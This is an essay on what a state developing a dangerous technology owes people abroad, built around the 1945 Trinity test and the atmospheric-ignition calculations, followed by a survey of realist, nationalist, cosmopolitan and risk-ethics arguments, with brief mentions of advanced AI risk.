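# What a nation developing dangerous technology owes the rest of humanity

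## What does a state decide for others when it develops a dangerous technology?

Some technologies can do harm far outside the country that builds them. A government that builds one, or lets private firms do so, answers to its own citizens, but most of the people it may endanger live elsewhere and had no part in choosing that government. Whether the government owes those people anything, and how they might gain some check on it, are questions for moral philosophy and international law. They have also been practical questions since July 16, 1945, when the United States exploded the first nuclear bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity.

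*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that more than 400 official spectators watched the Trinity test. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) gives estimates of the bomb's force from about 18,000 to 21,000 tons of TNT. One spectator, the chemist and wartime science administrator James Conant, later wrote that the light lasted so long that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had caught fire. Physicists on the project had earlier taken that possibility seriously enough to run calculations on it.

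### The fear that the air would burn

The idea that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere dates from the summer of 1942, when a small group of theorists met in Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller came in one day and asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if it gets hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei fuse into other elements and give off energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough for it to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculations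 and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

The best-known calculation is a later one by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. For the burning to spread, hot air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Where the three physicists lacked data, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They supposed, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At the closest point, the rate of loss was only about 1.6 times the rate of gain, but that was at roughly a hundred billion degrees, and a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air some 57 metres in radius to that temperature. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb of the time could heat the surrounding air or water to around one million degrees.

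Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. Their last sentence was less settled. The argument was complex and had no satisfactory experiments under it, they wrote, and this "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes that sentence in a paper on AI risk, Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, and presents the Trinity test as having gone ahead in spite of it. The dates do not allow this. The report is from August 14, 1946, thirteen months after the test. It is still some evidence about the state of knowledge in 1945, since the physicists can hardly have known more before the test than they did a year after it. Teller himself told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested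 on longer extrapolations from known facts. (He was arguing at the time that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make the earlier case look worse.)

Later work closed the gap. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory to the American energy agency, described a computer calculation that started from a 375-megaton explosion and set reaction rates far above the measured ones. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible", and no reputable physicist seems to dispute this now. So nobody was ever in danger from ignition. The case is useful because the people in charge had to act on what they knew at the time, which was a strong argument with little experimental support.

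### Who knew, and the three-in-a-million figure

Very few people heard of the problem before the test. The Berkeley theorists and Compton knew of it, and by July 1945 it was discussed widely enough at the test site for Fermi to offer bets on it. Bethe remembered the bet as a joke to relieve the tension, but CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), drawing on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, describes Fermi as worried about undiscovered phenomena. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans and later wrote a history of them, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with the civilian government. Adolf Hitler, however, did hear of it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end, got no clear answer, and discussed it with Hitler, who was not pleased.

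The public learned of the question after the war. According to Time, Bethe assured a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In March 1946 he wrote a public explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* because there had already been "much public discussion", and he insisted that physicists repeat the check before testing any improved bomb. The Konopinski report stayed secret until 1973. In the spring of 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, warned Bethe that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

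In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday supplement. As Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells it, Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the result was just under that. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. A newspaper report on the physicist Max Tegmark contained the same error, as *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) points out. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system.

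It is doubtful that Compton ever set such a threshold. Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that no such probability had existed, since ignition "is simply impossible". Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. CSER's *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself* quotes Compton's own statement of his condition, which contains no number. He told Oppenheimer that the team must never make the bombs unless it reached "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. That sounds like a demand for near-certainty, but according to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations that were supposed to provide it.

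Bethe's objection proves a little less than he thought, because "impossible" describes the physics, while a probability can also describe how sure someone is entitled to be. In July 1945 a physicist could be very sure of the answer without being entitled to put the chance at zero. The philosopher Richard Rudner similarly argued in 1953 that accepting a hypothesis means judging the evidence strong enough given what happens if the hypothesis is wrong, which is partly a moral judgement. The Hastings Center applies his argument to Trinity. The physicists were the right people to estimate the chance, but it is much less obvious that they, or the army, were the right people to decide what chance was small enough.

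### Whose risk it was

About 140 million people lived in the United States in 1945, and plausible estimates of the world's population that year range from 2.3 to 2.5 billion. Roughly 94 per cent of the people whose lives depended on the physicists being right therefore lived outside the United States. The three in a million figure is doubtful, but taken at face value and applied to 2.3 billion people, it gives an expected toll of about 6,900 deaths, some 6,500 of them outside the United States.

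A few people made the decision, but the possible harm would have fallen on everyone. Most of the gains went to the United States, though its allies and people living under Japanese occupation also stood to gain from an earlier end to the war. Secrecy kept American voters as ignorant as everyone else until August 1945. After that, they could vote out their government, and their senators could summon the physicist Hans Bethe. People in other countries, such as Peru, had no such power over the American government.

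A government whose own people would die in the same fire has reason to be careful, and Compton plainly was. But this only gives it reason to count the deaths of its own people. Suppose the project brings the country a gain B, the chance of catastrophe is p, and a catastrophe would do each person an amount of harm h. A government that counts only its own n citizens goes ahead as long as B is larger than p × h × n, so the highest risk it will accept is B/(h × n). If it counted all N people in danger, the limit would be B/(h × N). The first limit is N/n times the second, or about sixteen times with the figures for 1945. The model is crude, partly because it assumes the whole gain stays at home, but it shows how a government can be prudent on behalf of its voters and still run many times the risk that an impartial judge would allow.

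Later technologies have put governments in much the same position.

- Weapons tests continued for decades, and in 1954 the American hydrogen bomb Bravo, which its designers expected to yield six megatons, yielded fifteen in the Marshall Islands, as the *Bulletin* notes in a caption to its reprint of Bethe (1950).
- Nuclear reactors serve the country that runs them, but the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 reached much of Europe.
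- Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, would let one country change the weather of others by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.
- Pathogen research that makes a virus more transmissible in order to study it could start a pandemic through a single leak.
- Advanced AI is the leading current case, and Häggström objects that the head of one leading company has asked few or none of his eight billion fellow humans for permission to risk their lives.

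Bravo's fallout landed on islanders far from the voters who had paid for the test, whereas igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone. Private firms do most AI development. Nobody has a calculation for AI like the one for nitrogen, and Häggström and Tegmark both think the companies should have to produce a convincing risk estimate before they go further. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* finds the same problem in five episodes of research: who should decide whether such a project goes ahead, and how much risk may they accept?

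### Some terms

To impose a risk on someone is to expose them to a chance of harm they did not choose, whether or not the harm occurs. The United States therefore imposed a risk when it tested the atomic bomb in 1945 if igniting the atmosphere was a real possibility given the evidence its scientists had at the time. Someone who thinks that only the physical facts matter will say there was no risk. Even if there was one, theories of wrongful risk disagree about whether imposing it wronged anyone.

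A negative duty is a duty not to harm, and a positive duty is a duty to help or provide some good. Most people think negative duties are stricter, and that they apply to strangers abroad as well as to fellow citizens. For example, a rich country's duty not to poison a poor country's rivers is negative, while a duty to send it medicine is positive. The demand that a developing state (one that builds the dangerous technology, or lets firms on its territory build it) not endanger outsiders appeals to a negative duty. A demand that it share the technology's benefits with them would appeal to a positive duty and needs a separate argument.

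Sovereignty, a state's right to govern its own territory without taking orders from outside, can't settle the dispute because both sides can appeal to it. It is the usual defence of a state developing a dangerous technology. The United States could say that it was testing its own bomb in its own desert. But every other country could reply that burning air would have crossed its borders and violated its sovereignty too.

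Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision an externality. The sixteenfold gap above measures one. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying, and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Safety from a worldwide disaster fits this definition well. If one country gives up a dangerous project, every other country is safer even if it gives up nothing itself, so each has a reason to wait for the others to make the sacrifice.

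### What is owed, and what could be agreed

What a state developing a dangerous technology owes outsiders is a separate question from how it could come to accept oversight. Oversight here means inspection, approval or limitation of its activity by a body it does not control. Answering the first question requires arguments about harm, consent and fairness, with some help from the law. The second is about interests and bargaining, and history is more useful than philosophy for answering it. A state might refuse every inspector despite owing outsiders a great deal, and it might also let inspectors in when it owes outsiders nothing, because it wants its rivals to do the same.

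In 1946, after explaining at length why an atomic bomb would not set the sea on fire, Bethe wrote that the problem of "really overwhelming concern" was international control of the bomb, which no calculation could solve. In 1965, an interviewer asked Oppenheimer about talks with the Soviet Union to halt the spread of nuclear weapons. He answered that they were twenty years too late and should have begun the day after Trinity. The chance of agreement had changed in those twenty years, though the duty to seek it, if there was one, had not.

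### How a state can have a duty

A state has no conscience and acts only through people, so it may be unclear how it can owe outsiders anything. One answer is that states can be held to account because they can make decisions through fixed procedures, act on them and change course when given reasons. A more modest answer is that a state's duty is shorthand for what its officials and citizens owe in their public roles. The two answers differ on what a state is, but both allow for duties that outlast the people in office, as treaties and public debts do. Franklin Roosevelt, who had approved the atomic bomb project, died in April 1945, three months before the first test. If the duty to take care had been his alone, it would have ended with his death, and Harry Truman could have disclaimed it because he had made no promise himself.

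Bethe, Konopinski and Compton seem to have acted conscientiously, and it would be harsh to accuse any of them of neglecting the rest of humanity. Yet nothing suggests that anyone in the American government had the job of asking what foreigners would say about the risk. A state can fail in this way even when each of its officials does his own work properly. Only a state can remedy the failure, by creating an office with the authority to ask, setting a rule about what it must disclose, or making an agreement with other governments.

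A private company that builds a dangerous system has duties of its own, and the state does not take them over by allowing the work. But only the state can license the company, inspect it or shut it down, and the state speaks for the country when other governments complain. Choosing to leave the company alone is also a decision, and those abroad who bear the risk have no more say in it than people abroad had in the Trinity test.

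## How far may a government put its own people first?

A government that considers only its own citizens' interests will take far greater risks with the world than an impartial one would, but this is wrong only if it ought to consider other people's interests too. Most governments act as if they need not, or at least as if foreigners' interests matter much less, and there are serious arguments for doing so.

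### The government as an agent

Realism is the view that a government should pursue its nation's security and power rather than follow general moral rules. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, gave one of the clearest statements of this view in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), where he wrote that government is "an agent, not a principal". A government serves its society's interests as a lawyer serves a client's, without substituting its own conscience for society's. Those interests are military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. Kennan thought these needs come with being a sovereign state, so they are neither good nor bad, and a government owes nobody a moral justification for pursuing them.

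Hans Morgenthau, who helped establish realism as an academic theory, made the argument in more openly moral terms. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he accepted that a person may sacrifice himself for a principle, but argued that a statesman who puts a principle before his nation's survival sacrifices people in his care who never agreed to it. He therefore treated national survival as itself a moral principle. He also thought that a nation openly pursuing its interests is less dangerous than one on a moral crusade, because it can recognise that other nations have interests too.

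Kennan made a similar qualification. A government escapes moral reproach only if it conceives national security "reasonably, not extravagantly", and it loses this protection if it treats other countries' security needs as less legitimate than its own. This is a large concession, because if the United States needs no justification for wanting to avoid annihilation, neither does Peru. An American government considering a project that could annihilate Peru must therefore weigh a claim of the same kind that Americans make for themselves.

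He went further on what he called two "supreme dangers", a major war among industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. His first reason for putting them ahead of everything else was national interest, since nothing the Soviet Union could do to the United States short of nuclear war would be as bad. But he also asked whether there was not "an element of sacrilege" in staking the whole planet on the comforts, fears and rivalries of one generation. He admitted that some would call this a religious question, and it certainly goes beyond an agent's concern for his client.

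Morgenthau's later views moved in the same direction. In the 1960s he argued that nuclear weapons had broken the connection between force and policy, because no national aim could be worth an all-out nuclear war. He thought the nation-state could no longer do its most basic job, protecting its people, and he came to believe that the weapons required some control above the national level. So two of the most influential American realists made an exception for the technology that could do the most harm.

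The agency argument is also incomplete, because it specifies whose interests a government should serve but not what the government may do to other people in serving them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has attacked the thesis that a state may always let national interest alone decide its foreign policy. Hunt (2014), in *The Global Ethics of Helping and Harming*, repeats Buchanan's example of a parent who kills someone else's child to get a liver for her own. Being a parent gives her special duties to her child, but it does not cancel the duties she already had to everyone else. Kennan's lawyers and doctors are in the same position. A lawyer may fight hard for a client but may not poison the other side's witnesses. The client could not authorise the poisoning either, because people cannot give an agent a right they never had themselves.

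Hunt thinks Buchanan chose an extreme opponent. A realist could accept a few basic duties not to harm outsiders, put the nation first in everything else, and hold a position not very different from Buchanan's own moderate cosmopolitanism. This seems right, and Kennan already came close to this view. He thought some of the strongest moral demands are prohibitions, and gave the Ten Commandments as his example. A tougher realist, following Thomas Hobbes, would reply that moral restraint is foolish when no world government can make other states show it too. That may excuse a good deal when a rival poses an extreme threat, but it does not excuse the ordinary pursuit of wealth or influence.

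### Why compatriots might count for more

Compatriot partiality means giving the interests of fellow citizens more weight than the equally strong interests of outsiders. Philosophers who defend it mostly argue from what citizens share rather than from the job of a government.

The political philosopher David Miller thinks that members of a nation owe each other more simply because they identify with one another and with a common history, rather as members of a family do. Barry, in *Local Priorities, Universal Priorities, and Enabling Harm*, also refers to Miller's *On Nationality* (1995) for a practical argument that democracies with welfare systems may survive only where people believe that they belong together and must put one another first. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, objects that Miller gives no reason why people should have national feelings,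 or why they could not extend them to the rest of the world. Even if Miller is right, his argument explains why Danes may pay for each other's hospitals before they pay for anyone else's, but it gives no reason to think that they may harm people in other countries.

Thomas Nagel relies on law instead. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argued that because a state both forces its rules on its citizens and makes those rules in their name, they can demand to know why they should accept a system that leaves some of them much worse off than others for no good reason. On his view, foreigners can't make this demand, because a state that stops them at the border or taxes their goods isn't asking them to accept its laws as their own. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of notes from a philosophy course, reports that the students found this puzzling. Two of them wondered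 whether it had the perverse implication that subjects of a dictatorship have a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy, since nobody makes the dictatorship's rules in its subjects' name.

Outsiders still have claims in Nagel's theory. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* describes his division between egalitarian duties, which hold only among fellow citizens, and humanitarian duties, which hold among all human beings and require that everyone's basic needs are met. And a state's policies towards foreigners are justified, in the words that Pomona College quotes, only if they "do not violate their prepolitical human rights", meaning the rights that people have whether or not they share a government. A right not to be killed is about as clear an example as there could be. Nagel would therefore let a developing state keep the profits of its technology, but he gives it no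 permission to kill foreigners in order to earn them. (Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, think that he allows outsiders too little even so. They summarise his thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state.)

John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) asks what rules whole societies, rather than individuals, would accept for dealing with each other. The rules must suit both liberal societies and decent illiberal ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* explains, this method leads to weaker duties of distribution abroad than at home. Rich societies must help those too badly off to run a decent government, but only until they can run one, and they have no general duty to reduce inequality between countries. But the same rules require peoples to respect human rights and forbid them to make war except in self-defence.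 It is hard to imagine any people agreeing to a rule that let its neighbours risk its survival for profit.

### The cosmopolitan case

Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person counts equally as an object of moral concern, wherever they live. Peter Singer defends a demanding version of it. Almost everyone thinks that a passer-by must rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer sees no reason why it should matter if the child is thousands of miles away. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, accepts that this makes his "map of moral obligation" flat, meaning that distance doesn't reduce what we owe people, and asks his critics to whom they think we owe more. He considers the answer Henry Sidgwick gave in Victorian England. Sidgwick put parents, spouses and children first, then other relatives, friends, neighbours and fellow countrymen, and added that people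 perhaps owe more to their own race than to others. Few people would now defend favouring one's own race, though it must have felt as natural to many Victorians as favouring their countrymen. A strong feeling that we owe more to compatriots is therefore weak evidence that we do, although the preference may still be justified.

The usual reply is that a life with no favourites would hardly be worth living. Barry recounts how Bernard Williams mocked the idea that a man needs an impartial justification before he saves his wife instead of a stranger. The argument is convincing for wives but, as Goodin points out, much less so for compatriots, most of whom have never met.

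Rawls's earlier theory held that a society should not let accidents of birth determine how well people live. Charles Beitz argued in 1979 that the same reasoning should apply across borders, contrary to Rawls's own conclusions about international justice, because trade and investment had tied countries into a single scheme of cooperation. He added that no country has done anything to deserve the oil beneath it. Defenders of partiality have disputed Beitz's argument ever since, mainly by denying that trade creates the same kind of relationship as a common government.

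Thomas Pogge grants, for the sake of argument, that rich countries have hardly any duty to help poor ones. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* observes that even people who hold this minimal view accept a duty not to harm foreigners. Pogge argues that rich countries are breaking that duty through the trade rules and institutions they impose. Economists and philosophers have disputed for years whether these do harm the poor, but for a state with a dangerous technology only the duty itself matters, and hardly anyone rejects it. Singer would say that a government owes outsiders nearly everything it owes its citizens, and a minimalist would say that it owes them almost no help, but neither thinks that it may kill them for its own citizens' benefit.

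### Burdens that stop at the border

Goodin used international and domestic law as a rough guide to what people have settled on morally, and found a number of things that a state may do to its own people but not to foreigners. This contradicts the natural assumption that a state must always treat its citizens at least as well as foreigners.

- It can conscript its citizens even when they live abroad, but it can't conscript foreigners who live on its own territory (he notes that the United States did so with permanent residents all the same).
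- It can dam a river that runs wholly inside the country to the disadvantage of the citizens downstream, but not one that flows on into another country.
- It can let factories emit fumes that damage its citizens' health and property, as long as the fumes do not cross the frontier.
- It can cap what a company must pay its citizens after an accident. American law then limited the liability of nuclear reactor operators to $560 million. Had a reactor in Detroit spread contamination into Canada, the cap would have had no standing against Canadian claims.

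Law is an imperfect guide to morality, as he admits, and governments may have made these rules as much to guard their territory as out of conscience. Still, the rules follow a pattern in which being a compatriot strengthens a person's claim to help but weakens their claim not to bear burdens. If citizenship simply made every duty stronger, it would strengthen both claims.

One explanation is that a country is a club for mutual benefit. A government may make its citizens breathe some smoke because they also get the jobs and electricity. Foreigners get neither, so they should not have to breathe it. By the same reasoning, Americans had less cause than foreigners to complain about the Trinity test.

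Goodin does not think that the club model can be the whole story. It would exclude people born with severe disabilities, who may never contribute as much as they receive, and it would have to admit guest workers, whom many countries keep out of full membership however much they contribute. He prefers to see duties to compatriots as duties to everyone, divided up for convenience. If a hundred bathers all swim out to one drowning man, they get in each other's way, so the beach appoints a lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient a doctor for the same reason. States are assigned the care of their own citizens because this works better than having every government look after everybody. (This resembles the trusteeship view, on which a government holds its powers partly on behalf of humanity.)

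On this account, a government may favor its own people only because everyone else has a government to look after them. A person without one, such as a stateless refugee, becomes the responsibility of all states together. Technologies that threaten the whole world strain this arrangement, a problem the account leaves out. Peru's government, for example, could not protect Peruvians from the risk at the Trinity nuclear test. Unless the duty to protect them lapsed altogether, it had to fall on the American government, the only one able to carry it out.

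### Why no single weight will do

One could try to set a numerical limit on how much more a government may count its citizens' well-being than outsiders'. Suppose a project gives a country's citizens a net gain of 95 units of well-being and causes outsiders a loss of 760. An impartial judge would reject it, because the world loses 665 units overall. A government that counts each citizen's unit w times as heavily as an outsider's would approve it if 95 × w is greater than 760, so w must be more than eight. The dispute about partiality would then be about whether a government may use a weight that high.

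But whether eight is too high depends on how the outsiders come to lose 760. Barry compares two cases. In the first, a rich country spends a large sum on a slight road improvement that makes serious accidents a little less likely. The same money could have saved many hundreds of lives if spent on clean water somewhere poorer. Most people think the country may fix its road, and many would say it should. In the second, a country dumps toxic waste in a neighbour's water supply. Most people think this is wrong even if it would spare the country's own citizens a much larger health problem.

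No single value of w fits both verdicts. Approving the road would require counting a citizen's life as worth hundreds of foreign lives or more, while forbidding the dumping would require giving a citizen's health less weight than a foreigner's. This is why Barry denies that there is any fixed exchange rate between the interests of locals and outsiders. Following Pogge, he attributes the difference between the verdicts to the first country failing to prevent harm and the second causing it.

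The obvious fix is to give harm its own weight. If a unit of harm done counts five times as much as a unit of help withheld, the project needs 95 × w to be greater than 5 × 760, so w must now be more than 40. This is better, but a large enough gain at home would still justify any amount of harm abroad. Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, describe reasons against doing harm as closer to a limit. Nobody may break John's arm to stop Sue from breaking theirs, or even to stop her from breaking both Helen's and Alice's, though this would mean one broken arm instead of two. So neither the size of the benefit nor the fact that it goes to oneself is enough to justify the harm.

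This matters even when a project is good for the world. If the figures were reversed, so that citizens gained 760 and outsiders lost 95, the total would be positive even with everyone's interests counted equally. But the outsiders could still ask why they should bear a loss for other people's gain. The total doesn't show whether the 95 stands for a few deaths or for thousands of people with a slightly worse view, and the outsiders' complaint would be much stronger in the first case.

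An absolute ban on risking harm to outsiders would go too far, because it would shut down every power station and every aeroplane, each of which puts some stranger in a little danger. The limit has to allow some risks, though it is hard to say which. Still, an argument that justifies favouring one's own people in the case of the road doesn't automatically justify it in the case of the waste, and a dangerous technology is usually much more like the waste.

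### When harming and not helping are hard to tell apart

All of this relies on the distinction between harming people and failing to help them, which some philosophers think has become blurred. In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, Lichtenberg starts from the traditional view that it is easy not to harm people, since one only has to refrain from killing, robbing and attacking them. But in a connected world, she argues, people also do harm by driving, flying, and buying shirts and telephones, even though no single purchase is enough to injure anybody. If ordinary life harms strangers all the time, a strict duty not to harm them looks nearly impossible to keep. One might then relax that duty until it is no stricter than the duty to help, but outsiders would lose their best argument as a result.

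Her own answer preserves part of the distinction. Anyone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out, and has a further reason to do so if he pushed the child in. Having caused the harm always adds a reason to help, but she notes that this does not show how strong the added reason is. If the reason to help was already very strong, the extra one may not make a large difference. This is a fair point, but it gives little support to a government that wants to act freely, because it narrows the gap by taking the duty to help more seriously.

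Responsibility for harm blurs when millions of people each contribute a little. Some dangerous technologies cause harm this way. For example, no single refrigerator made the hole in the ozone layer. A hydrogen bomb test is different, because one government decides to carry it out and the explosion spreads fallout without anyone else's help. Distance makes the victims harder to see, but the test is still much closer to an ordinary assault than to a small contribution like buying a shirt.

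Farm subsidies are a difficult case. Newspapers have accused rich countries of killing cotton growers in poor countries, who go out of business when rich countries subsidise their own farmers. Barry and Øverland argue that subsidies and tariffs enable harm but don't do it. On their view, a country has not killed the growers just because they would have lived under a different policy. If a man ducks out of the way of a car and it hits the woman behind him, he has not harmed her, even though she would have been safe had he stood still. By contrast, a driver who swerves to avoid a child and runs over someone's foot has harmed that person, even if he was right to swerve.

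Barry thinks a country may favour its own people more when it enables harm than when it does harm, but less than when it merely fails to prevent harm. He says he has not argued for this, and others disagree. Pogge seems to treat enabling harm as no better than doing it, while some philosophers think it is no worse than failing to help.

The dispute affects many states that develop dangerous technology, because private firms often build it. A government that explodes a bomb causes the harm that follows, but one that only permits a company to run a risky laboratory might say that the company would cause any epidemic. The law that Goodin surveyed gives this excuse little support, since it also forbids a state to let private factories send damaging fumes across the border. A government that licenses the laboratory, pays for some of its work and caps its liability has also done more than permit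 it to operate.

Even the middle position requires quite a lot of such a government. Barry writes that if states may not enable serious harm abroad just to spare themselves minor costs, there is a strong initial case for international regulation wherever they are most likely to do so. If they may, there is an equally strong case for letting each country regulate itself. Inspecting a laboratory costs very little compared with a pandemic, so a government that refused to do it because of the expense would be favouring its own people more than most defenders of partiality allow.

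## When does exposing people abroad to a risk wrong them?

Hardly anyone thinks a government may kill foreigners to benefit its own citizens. But a dangerous technology usually creates only a risk of killing them, and it is not obvious what a duty not to kill implies about a one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

Banning all such risks would go too far, since it would forbid even driving. The opposite extreme is to allow any act whose total benefits exceed its total risks, which is roughly how professional risk analysts reason. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects with the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The factory's benefits to the country as a whole may outweigh the harm from its pollution, yet the neighbours take the whole health risk and get only a small share of the money.

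Waiting to see what happens doesn't help us judge whether imposing a risk was wrong, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a very heavy load. If engineers send the load across without reinforcing the bridge, and it holds, most people would still say they acted wrongly. The Trinity test could have been wrong in the same way.

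Philosophers have looked for a principle between banning all risk and simply adding up harms and benefits, and a hypothetical project makes their answers easier to compare. In this example, a state with 400 million citizens, in a world of 8 billion, wants to develop a technology that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone and will otherwise save a million lives. The expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people) is 800,000, of which 760,000 are abroad, because 95 per cent of people live outside the state. Each person's risk is slightly lower than an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year.

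### Expected value

A project's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Here a million lives saved outweigh 800,000 expected deaths, so the project passes by about 200,000 lives. This sum doesn't depend on where the million people live. If they all live in the state developing the technology, the project still passes, even though outsiders bear 760,000 expected deaths and gain nothing.

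The best argument for expected value is that it works in the long run. Hansson accepts this for road safety, where there are so many accidents that luck evens out, and a government that always picks the measure with the fewest expected deaths will save the most lives. But luck can't even out in a single event. The project's 800,000 expected deaths are an average of two outcomes, one in which no one dies and one in which everyone does, and if everyone dies there are no later decisions to make up for it. Hansson thinks a nuclear war could not be evened out even if people made every decision in the world by expected value. This removes the main reason for trusting the calculation here, though it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

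Judging risks by expected value also rules out some reasonable kinds of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that many people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, even though the first option's expected toll is twice as high. They accept more expected deaths to make a disaster less likely, and a project that might kill everyone risks the largest disaster possible.

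Fairness can also conflict with choosing the option that has the best expected total. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if he sends the repairman and ten if he does not, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him. This example gives less support to outsiders who object to the invented project, because nobody in that case faces a high risk and citizens face the same risk as everybody else, so the outsiders' complaint has to be about who gets the benefits.

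### Paying the victims

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick started from individual rights instead of totals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation, and he found no natural place to draw the line. His tradition holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities of harm should be too small.

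Nozick would let people do some risky things, but not everything, as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. If people could break each other's arms whenever they were willing to pay, everyone would live in fear, and paying the person with the broken arm would do nothing for those who had only been afraid. So a society may ban acts that frighten people in general, while allowing less alarming ones if victims get compensation. Nozick also saw that compensation can be unfair to the victim. If it leaves him exactly as well off as before, the person who imposed the risk keeps all the gain, whereas in a deal made beforehand they would have split it.

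Compensation cannot work when the harm is extinction, because nobody would survive to pay or receive it. If the project goes well, there are no victims to compensate. The state would never have to pay in either case, so it could promise victims any sum without setting money aside.

Even when people survive, it may be impossible to tell who the victims are. Hansson gives the example of 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About fifteen get leukaemia, ten of whom would have had it anyway, and no doctor can say which ten. If the chemical instead raises their rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, even a statistician could not tell the extra cases from chance variation. Fallout can do harm in the same way, by slightly raising the risk to each person in a very large population.

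A state could instead pay people abroad in advance for bearing the risk. If they wanted an average of $1,000 each to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which is about the rate American regulators use to value safety measures, the bill would be $7.6 trillion. The state could reduce the bill by offering less to people in poor countries, who might accept it, but that would take advantage of their poverty.

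Nozick thought that people who are forbidden to do something risky are sometimes owed compensation. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains how he applied this to private law enforcement. A dominant protection agency, his model of an early state, may forbid others to enforce their own rights by risky methods, but it must compensate them. A state developing dangerous technology might demand payment on similar grounds for giving up its project. However, Nozick limited the principle to activities that nearly everyone takes part in and that are a serious loss to give up. Someone forbidden to drive because of epilepsy is owed compensation, but someone forbidden to play Russian roulette with strangers is not. A project that might kill everyone, and that few or no other countries are attempting, looks more like Russian roulette.

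### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson thinks all these theories concentrate on the size of a risk and neglect who imposes it on whom. It matters, for example, whether a man risks his own life or somebody else's to make a fortune. Hansson therefore begins with a right not to have other people expose you to danger, and asks when they may override that right.

He reaches his answer by trying out simpler rules. If people could expose a woman to a risk only when it brought her a greater benefit, she could stop strangers from driving through her town, since their trips do nothing for her. But she can drive too, and nearly everyone is better off if everyone may drive, so the rule should allow people to impose the same kind of risk on each other. That rule is still too narrow, because she may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, while she buys things from a factory that endangers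 somebody else. The test should therefore be whether the whole system of risk-taking works to her advantage.

Even that would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society, while an upper class gets nearly all the benefits. So Hansson adds a fairness condition. In his final version, nobody should be exposed to a risk unless the exposure is part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage.

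If the million lives that the technology saves are all in the state developing it, the project fails this test. A farmer in Peru bears as much risk as any citizen of that state and gets nothing in return. If the lives saved are spread around the world in proportion to population, each person gets a 1 in 8,000 chance of being saved and bears a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so the project could pass.

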